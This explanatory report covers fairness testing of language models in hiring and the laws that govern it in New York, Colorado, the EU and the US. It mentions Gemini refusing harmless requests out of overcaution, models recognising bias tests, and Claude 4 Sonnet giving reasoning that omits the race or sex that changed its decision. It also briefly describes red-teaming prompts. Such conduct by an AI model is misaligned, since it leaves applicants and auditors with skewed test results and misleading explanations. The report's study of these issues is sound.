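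A summary can't pass or fail an applicant, so a tester might check whether the summaries are equally good for each group. One common quality metric, ROUGE, measures how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary reproduces. Each of the five models had nearly equal ROUGE scores across groups. Llama-2-7B had the best average, so a company might well have chosen it. But when the simulated manager used its summaries, interview rates differed by about 5% between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. With another model's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%.

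In one pair of summaries of the same CV, the summary for "Diego Hernandez" got a higher ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris" but was shorter and less warm, and a simulated manager chose to interview only Harris. Zollo and colleagues found that comparing the summaries' length, sentiment and mentions of relevant qualities gave a better warning of unequal interview decisions than comparing ROUGE scores. Because the manager was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how large the gap in interviews would be in a real office.

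Tests for offensive output are also unreliable. In *red teaming*, testers try to provoke a model into bad answers, often using prompts written by another model. Zollo and colleagues tested four chatbots for hostility to women, using prompts from seven models. Llama3-8B ranked worst overall, but a company that used only prompts from Mistral-7B would have ranked it best. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but a company that can choose which model writes the prompts can strongly influence the result.

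### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that better measurement would not solve the problem. It reviews the standard technical definitions of fairness and concludes that a general-purpose model either can't satisfy them or falls outside their scope.

Removing nationality from ordinary text is harder than deleting the nationality column from a bank's records. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Even if a developer removed every explicit mention of nationality, a model could often infer it from the way someone writes.

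Metrics that compare groups are calculated on a population, and a general-purpose model doesn't have a fixed one. Suppose a model recommends 80% of applicants with degrees and 40% of those without. In a city where half of group A and half of group B have degrees, it recommends 60% of each group. In another city, 75% of group A and 25% of group B have degrees, so it recommends 70% of group A and 50% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.71. The same model passes the four-fifths rule in the first city and fails it in the second.

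Different uses also need different information. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to consider whether a patient could be pregnant. Removing information about sex from the model would help the lender but harm the patient.

Some fairness definitions stop making sense when applied to language models. A search engine can try to share visits fairly among websites, but if a language model answers a question about roasting coffee beans without sending the user to any website, there are no visits to share.

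Anthis and colleagues largely agree with the obvious objection that nobody needs a model to be fair at everything, and that an employer can test the one use it cares about. They recommend evaluations for specific contexts. They also acknowledge that their argument isn't a mathematical proof and that they haven't measured how far a model could partly satisfy the metrics. The paper's title therefore overstates its findings, but the argument is still a serious problem for a provider that wants one certificate for every customer. Testing 20 uses in ten countries, with New York's fourteen combinations of race and sex, would require 2,800 selection rates, and some of the uses wouldn't have a selection rate to calculate.

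### Changing only the name

To test a language model in a specific use such as hiring, researchers usually borrow the *correspondence method* from studies of human employers. They make copies of an application that differ only in details signalling race or sex, usually the name, and compare the model's decisions.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They changed names, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight language models then gave each version a hiring score from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones.

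A low impact ratio could come from the model or from a difference in the applicants' qualifications. Changing only the name on an application rules out the second explanation. But a model that never sees names passes this test automatically, even if it penalises something else that is more common in one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed.

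### Results on newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using 6,006 American job postings. They created four pairs of candidates for each posting. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

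Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Here are the results for some of the models, where a positive gap favours white names:

| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
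| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results were weak, and none significantly favoured white names. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave well may explain the reversal, but they didn't test this and had only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues had found that a version of GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates when it scored teachers, so even that model's bias may depend on the version or the task.

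Gaps of this size are more likely to break the four-fifths rule when the employer is more selective. A three-point gap between selection rates of 50% and 47% gives an impact ratio of 0.94. The same gap between 10% and 7% gives 0.70, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted about 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

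The order of the list affected the rankings at least as much as race did. Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The models also recognised obvious tests. After they ranked four applications that were identical except for the names, they were asked an open question about the task's purpose, and 89% of the time they described it as a test of fairness or bias. They had ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they might not do so when they don't recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely identified as tests.

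Some employers use a type of language model that none of these tests covers. These *embedding models* turn a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested three such models and found that they favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The white names were much more common in the text the researchers used to match them, so the models may partly have been responding to how familiar a name was. Still, an employer that relied on Gao and colleagues' results to approve an embedding model could be badly wrong about which group was at risk.

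### Why a clean result doesn't transfer

The same model can pass a fairness test with one prompt and fail it with another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found racial gaps close to zero when they used simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9%.

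Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. In another experiment with 18 models and anonymised CVs, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking for a rationale slightly increased the average disparity. An employer therefore can't assume that asking a model for its reasoning will reduce disparities.

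A stricter prompt may increase the gap without changing how the model responds to names. Suppose a Black-sounding name adds one point to a score out of 100. If 1% of applicants are less than a point below the pass mark, the name changes one decision in 100. If the employer moves the pass mark so that 5% of applicants are that close, the name changes five in 100. This can't explain every result, but it shows why a tester needs to use the employer's real level of selectivity.

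Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways and found no effect on the racial gap. But they used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't rule out a gap when an employer adds several paragraphs about itself.

A model's explanation won't reliably reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Instructions may not fix the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese hiring study, found that five models favoured women and that telling them to be gender-neutral did not significantly reduce the bias.

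Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They found a direction $u$ in those calculations that distinguished, for example, male from female candidates. If $v$ is the model's internal state and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the correction is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If men average 3 along the direction and women average 1, the correction sets everyone to 2. This correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in the four open models tested, with little loss of general ability in two of them. An employer that can use a model only through the provider's website can't make this change itself. The correction would also be a poor choice for a medical assistant that needs to know a patient's sex.

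### When equal treatment is the mistake

In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to create images of people, three weeks after launching it. Users who asked for German soldiers from the Nazi era had received pictures of racially diverse ones, and MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports a similar problem with America's Founding Fathers. Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes his explanation that the company's tuning to make the system show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

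Showing a range of people is a sensible default for a request such as "a doctor", but it produces inaccurate images of historical soldiers. A test that rewarded diversity in every image would have given Gemini a higher score for making this mistake.

Many fairness tests for language models require the answer to stay the same whatever group the question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of these tests in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 reward identical treatment. But the law sometimes requires or permits treating groups differently. The US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear can refuse a baseball cap but may have to make an exception for a hijab.

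Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half that a model gets right. *Contextual awareness* is the number of correct distinctions in the first half, divided by that number plus the distinctions the model draws in the second half. If a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of 1,000 that don't, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that treats everyone identically scores zero for difference awareness.

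"Fairness through Difference Awareness" tests whether language models recognize when groups differ or should be treated differently. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their scores on the new tests. Some models that had correctly identified an occupation as mostly female answered, after this instruction, that neither sex was overrepresented.

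Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated four of the eight sets of questions with newer models. They also tried a two-step prompt that asks whether group membership matters before asking for an answer. This table shows difference awareness for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Topic | Plain question | Told to be unbiased | Two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 0% | 42% |
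| Offensive phrases | 27% | 9% | 44% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 5% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 2% | 56% |

The two-step prompt can cause errors of its own by making a model draw too many distinctions. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna treated group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was 50%. This lowered its overall accuracy from 60% to 52%.

The right answers on these four topics depend on values, and someone who opposes affirmative action would dispute the answer key. The legal questions are a firmer basis for a rule, but Wang and colleagues built them from only 66 scenarios of each kind, and the questions reflect US law at the end of 2024.

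### What an employer can still check

An employer can make a language model testable by giving it a defined task and recording the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the information the model receives, and how its answer affects the decision. The employer could then run a name-swap test before using the model on real applicants, without collecting data on anyone's race or sex.

The test also needs relatively little data. If the model gives different answers to 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, the employer needs about 4,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. Detecting the same gap among real applicants would take about 39,000 people from each group if selection rates were near 50%. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several formats and planting a known disparity to check that the test can detect it.

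After launch, the employer still needs to log real decisions and calculate impact ratios, because a name-swap test can't detect every disparate impact. The employer also has to rerun the test if it changes the prompt or the provider replaces the model. The provider also has a reason to help. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against applicants.

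Neither the employer nor the chatbot's provider can check whether a fairness rule is met when a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks a slightly different question each time. The employer has no fixed prompt to test and may not know that the recruiter is using the chatbot. The provider may have the conversations, but it doesn't know who got an interview.

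## How lawmakers and researchers propose to write the duty

To cover the recruiter with the chatbot, a lawmaker could write a precise rule about chatbots, but new software might soon make the rule obsolete. The lawmaker could instead impose a general duty to take reasonable care, which would leave the employer guessing what to do. Colorado has passed both kinds of law since 2024, first a general duty to prevent discrimination and then, to replace it, a list of mostly checkable tasks.

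### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether lawmakers work out what the law requires in advance or leave that to a court afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to use, because under a standard every company has to predict what a court would decide. Companies are also more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

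Suppose a good rule costs $W$ more to write than a standard, and $N$ companies have to follow it. If each company spends $a_R$ on compliance under the rule and $a_S$ under the standard, the rule is cheaper overall when

$$N(a_S - a_R) > W$$

If the rule costs an extra $5 million to write and cuts each company's costs from $30,000 to $10,000, it pays for itself once it covers more than 250 companies. Far more than 250 employers use software to screen applicants, which seems to favour rules.

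But this calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. If wrong results that a court would have avoided cost an average of $25,000 per company, the rule costs more than it saves, however many companies it covers. This is a serious risk for fairness rules because the right groups, metric and comparison differ from one decision to another.

A rule can still be detailed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates when a law's content is set from how precise it is. New York's hiring law applies one formula to every scoring tool, but a more detailed rule could set different cut-offs for different uses. It would lead to fewer mistakes but take more work to write.

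The strongest argument for fixed rules is that they leave companies less room for excuses. Under a standard, a company can argue that a fairer model would cost too much, or choose whichever metric makes it look best, and a regulator who knows much less about the model may struggle to answer. A fixed formula removes the choice of metric and lets outsiders compare results across companies. It also applies from the start, whereas a court may not decide what a standard requires until a model has rejected thousands of people. An inspector needs less expertise to apply a formula, which matters for an agency like New York's, whose commissioner said it had no special knowledge of AI or discrimination.

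New York's experience also shows the limits of this argument, because employers there had little room to dispute the formula but could still decide that the law didn't cover their tools.

Standards are easier to apply to new technology than formulas are. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, before software scored CVs, but Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's question for any screening method still works: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A court can ask this about an online game or a language model. New York's formulas need a score or a selection, so they can't be applied to software that only writes summaries of CVs.

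### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to adopt a comprehensive law on building and using AI systems, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's client note for the law firm Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The act covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. It required providers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact.

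The duty was a standard, but the act attached more concrete tasks to it. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year, including its risks of discrimination. A company that completed these tasks would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had taken such care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

That presumption could have given companies some of the certainty of a rule, but the act set no metric or maximum gap. A deployer could therefore finish its assessment on time and still not know whether an impact ratio of 0.75 required a change.

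The act never took effect, so no company had to find out. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, recounts failed attempts to amend the act in the regular and special sessions of 2025. Legislators did postpone its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs the compliance company GLACIS.

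In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, claiming that it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe this as the first federal intervention in a challenge to a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and the court did so on 27 April, according to the National Law Review. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

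### What Colorado removed and kept

The new law removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead sets these main duties from 1 January 2027:

| Duty | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| The provider tells deployers about the system's intended uses, training data, limits and important updates | The documents cover each item |
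| The deployer gives people notice that it uses the system | The notice is easy to find |
| The deployer explains an adverse decision within 30 days | The dates of the decision and the explanation |
| Both keep records for at least three years | The records exist |
| The deployer tells people how to correct false data | It answered their requests |
| The deployer offers human review where "commercially reasonable" | The reviewer had training and authority |

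Most of these duties resemble the data rules that engineers find easy to check. Human review is harder to check because the reviewer must not "default to the system output". If reviewers confirm 98 of 100 decisions, the system may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its output without reading the files.

Colorado's law covers more tools than New York's. An employer that gives a model's score 20% of the weight and an interview 80% would fall outside New York's law. The same employer would probably have to comply with Colorado's, which covers any output that affects the decision and is more than a minimal factor in it.

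The law's exclusions could still leave some important uses uncovered. It doesn't cover tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review. In Zollo and colleagues' simulation, language models that summarised CVs led to unequal interview rates, and a tool like that could be exempt from all of these duties. The law also excludes advertising, and it excludes chatbots that nobody intended for such decisions if the provider's policy prohibits that use. If a recruiter pastes CVs into one of these chatbots, the law may apply after all, because the recruiter intends to use it for a hiring decision.

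None of the new duties requires anyone to calculate a selection rate. But the new law does mention discrimination, contrary to what Levi and Ghaemmaghami claim. Providers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when a system materially influences a decision, and complying with the new duties is not a defence.

Courts must also divide the fault between the two companies. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the provider's model 60% responsible and the employer's cut-off 40%. The law voids any contract term that would make the employer pay the provider's $60,000 share. The provider is liable only for uses that it intended, documented or marketed, which gives it a reason to specify the cut-offs it has tested. The applicant still has to prove discrimination, and employers no longer have to write the assessments that might have contained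 the evidence.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Why Colorado changed course

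Industry critics called the 2024 act unworkable and said it would be hardest on small companies. The vagueness of "reasonable care" gives their criticism some support, and Polis had doubts well before the lawsuit. But the act never took effect, so there's no record of companies trying to comply and failing.

Businesses also object to parts of the narrower law, so vagueness about discrimination can't explain all of the opposition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that some of the draft's requirements were "operationally infeasible" and asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The draft kept the January start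 date, with only a promise that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

Federal pressure is the explanation that best fits the timing of Colorado's narrower act. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the original Colorado act and directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Legislators had failed to agree on a narrower act in 2025, but they passed one within weeks of xAI's lawsuit.

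The timing isn't conclusive, because the act's June start date would have pressured lawmakers that spring anyway. EPIC also notes that Polis had supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The lawsuit probably helped people who already wanted a narrower law, so Colorado's reversal is weak evidence that a duty of care can't work.

California will soon provide another test of procedural duties. Its rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but only for businesses that California's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

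### Europe's late technical standards

The EU's AI Act also began with a broad legal standard, requiring providers of high-risk systems to take "appropriate" measures against bias in their data. European standards bodies are supposed to make this duty more concrete by writing technical standards. A provider that follows an approved technical standard will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

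In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers left the expensive work of writing the rule to technical committees. The two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025. The European Commission cited the missing technical standards when it proposed a delay. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

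If the duty had started on time, companies would have had to follow it before anyone had spelled out what it required. With the delay, job and loan applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, although the EU's equality laws still apply.

Technical standards will leave some uncertainty even after they arrive. Following them creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act, so a provider could follow every step and still lose a discrimination case. A standards committee could reasonably specify how to calculate and report a disparity, but courts would still have to decide whether the disparity is justified.

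### The federal and state dispute over disparate impact

Lawmakers in the United States also have to consider whether a duty based on disparate impact will survive. In April 2025 an executive order set the goal of eliminating this kind of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring quote it. The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which answered a request from the EEOC's chair, supplied the legal argument:

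1. Nearly every job requirement or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group.
2. An employer that fears liability will look at results by race and change its practices because of them.
3. Changing a practice to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination, even if the new practice is neutral on its face.
4. The government can't pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself.
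5. Courts should therefore use disparate impact only to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

Former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal. According to Husch Blackwell, they argue that the statute has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also object that the opinion offers no evidence that this liability leads employers to make decisions based on race.

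The worry about pressure is reasonable in principle. In the earlier loan example, separate cut-offs for each group were the cheapest way for the bank to equalise approval rates. But in 1991 Congress banned employers from doing this with employment tests. Employers can also respond to the pressure in other ways, such as by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance. The opinion would be more convincing with evidence of how employers usually respond.

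The opinion also criticises the federal guidelines for their detail. They require an employer that wants to prove a test is job-related to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the method. The opinion's own test is less detailed and easier to satisfy, but an employer that followed the old list knew what evidence to collect. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

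In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including New York and California but not Colorado, replied with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance creates no new obligations, but the attorneys general can enforce their own states' discrimination laws whatever federal agencies do.

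The attorneys general recommend that employers collect data to check that their practices are fair, but the Office of Legal Counsel objects that the guidelines push employers to study results by race, because an employer often can't know whether it has a disparity until it looks. An employer in New York City may have to publish impact ratios under local law, then be accused of discrimination if it changes its tool to improve them. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, and New York's audits leave it out too.

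### Thresholds that start an investigation

To keep the useful features of fixed rules while avoiding some of their mistakes, researchers have proposed, among other things, treating a threshold such as 0.8 as a reason to investigate instead of a pass mark. This would stop a company from presenting a passing ratio as proof of fairness. The federal guidelines use the four-fifths rule in a similar way.

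Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 jobs, each with 100 applicants from each of two groups. In 900 jobs, the tool selects half of both groups on average. In the other 100, its true selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.7. Because of chance, the two possible tests would flag roughly these numbers:

| | Even-handed tools flagged (of 900) | Unequal tools flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
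| Ratio below 0.8 and statistically significant | 50 | 60 |

If the regulator used the ratio as a pass mark, more than half of the tools that failed would be even-handed, and 20 unequal tools would get a certificate. If the ratio only triggered an investigation, the regulator could clear the even-handed tools and examine whether the disparities in the others were justified, which the ratio alone can't show.

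This requires 180 investigations, or 110 with the stricter test. Few agencies could carry out that many. The Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026) found that the EEOC had reached its lowest staffing level in over 40 years and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its lawyers.

A law could require companies to do the first investigation themselves, as Upstart did when its monitor used a ratio of 0.90 as a trigger. The trigger led to a detailed search that found a plausible alternative, but there was no agreement to use it. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide what happens after an investigation is triggered.

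### Testing each job at each employer

Bommasani and colleagues propose testing each position separately to detect disparities that disappear in pooled data. The evidence for this is strong, at least for one vendor: pymetrics' pooled ratios passed even though dozens of positions had adverse impact. Testing each employer separately would also let the auditor use the employer's real cut-off instead of the median.

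The main drawback is that many serious disparities would go undetected. With 30 applicants from each group, a test for one job has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true gap is at least about 34 percentage points, such as 67% versus 33%. A regulator could let an employer combine several years of applications for the same job, but this would delay detection and might mix results from different versions of the tool.

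Alongside the pooled ratio, a vendor could publish how many positions it tested, how many had too few applicants and how many had a ratio below 0.8. Vendors already pool the data needed for this for New York's audits. Applicants still wouldn't learn which employer had the problem, but customers would see that they shouldn't rely on the average.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

An employer can accurately measure a disparity and publish it every year without changing anything. A duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives addresses this. Experiments on lending and census data show that less discriminatory models often exist, though the gains can be small and may not hold on new data. The experiments don't show how companies would behave if the law required a search.

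The largest drawback for a company may be the accuracy it has to give up. A regulator could set the acceptable loss, for example at 1% of expected profit, and let the company choose how to search. Upstart and its monitor might have reached an agreement if a regulator had set such a figure. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies already pick their own.

The federal opinion makes this duty riskier for American employers. It requires an alternative to work "just as well", so the bank's renter model, with 17 defaults instead of 16, would probably not qualify. An employer could also reject an alternative if its cost or effectiveness were "reasonably debatable".

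Under the opinion, a court could infer intentional discrimination if an employer refuses even an equally good alternative, but adopting the alternative in order to change the racial balance also counts as intentional discrimination. To avoid both risks, the employer would have to adopt it for some other reason.

### Retesting when the system changes

Continuous monitoring is meant to keep people from relying on an old result after the system has changed. In Barcelona's audit, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank sharply over five years, which is good evidence that results can change a lot. Meta's advertising system shows that a company can correct disparities while a product is running. But an employer with few applicants may have to wait years for a reliable result, and frequent tests produce false alarms.

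Regulators could reduce this cost by requiring a new test when something important changes. Colorado's new law requires providers to tell deployers about any update likely to materially affect a system's outputs, and to keep version numbers and lists of changes for three years. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they have that effect. The law doesn't require a new test, but an auditor could use the version records to see whether a published ratio came from the current version.

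Model updates are only part of the problem, because an employer may raise its cut-off or attract different applicants while the model stays the same. The employer would have to record those changes itself. Monthly checks of applicant numbers and cut-offs could be a sensible way to decide when to run the full test, since they take little work and need no data on race.

### A central register of audits

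New York's audits are scattered across employers' websites, and some of the earliest have already disappeared. A public register would keep the audits available in one place, at little cost to employers that had already paid for one. It would also help an agency see which employers had missed the yearly deadline.

Large-scale reporting is feasible. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to send the EEOC workforce data each year, under a 60-year-old requirement that the agency now wants to end.

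However, a register that accepts only audits would repeat New York's biggest problem, because an employer missing from it might be exempt rather than breaking the law. The law could instead require large employers to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why they don't need one, including how much weight they give any automated score. An agency could then check a random sample of the statements. This would cost much more than a website, and employers with low ratios would probably resist.

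Registers also need maintenance, as the outdated Dutch entry on Amsterdam's Smart Check shows. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but its entries don't have to include selection rates.

### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can find faults that the rule's author didn't anticipate. For example, Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system and found a loss of reach that the official targets didn't measure. Bommasani and colleagues could examine individual jobs because pymetrics gave them the data. Together, these studies make the evidence for researcher access stronger than the evidence for most of the other proposals.

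Researchers' access to company data usually depends on the company's consent, and companies with bad results have the least reason to agree. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms, but it doesn't cover an ordinary hiring vendor. Extending such a right would raise concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

Amsterdam's arrangement with journalists is one way to limit those risks. Officials ran the journalists' tests and gave them only the totals. A regulator could require large vendors to do the same for approved researchers.

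The vendor would also have to keep old models and data, since Amsterdam couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. In the EU, keeping the data could conflict with Article 4a, which requires organisations to delete sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.
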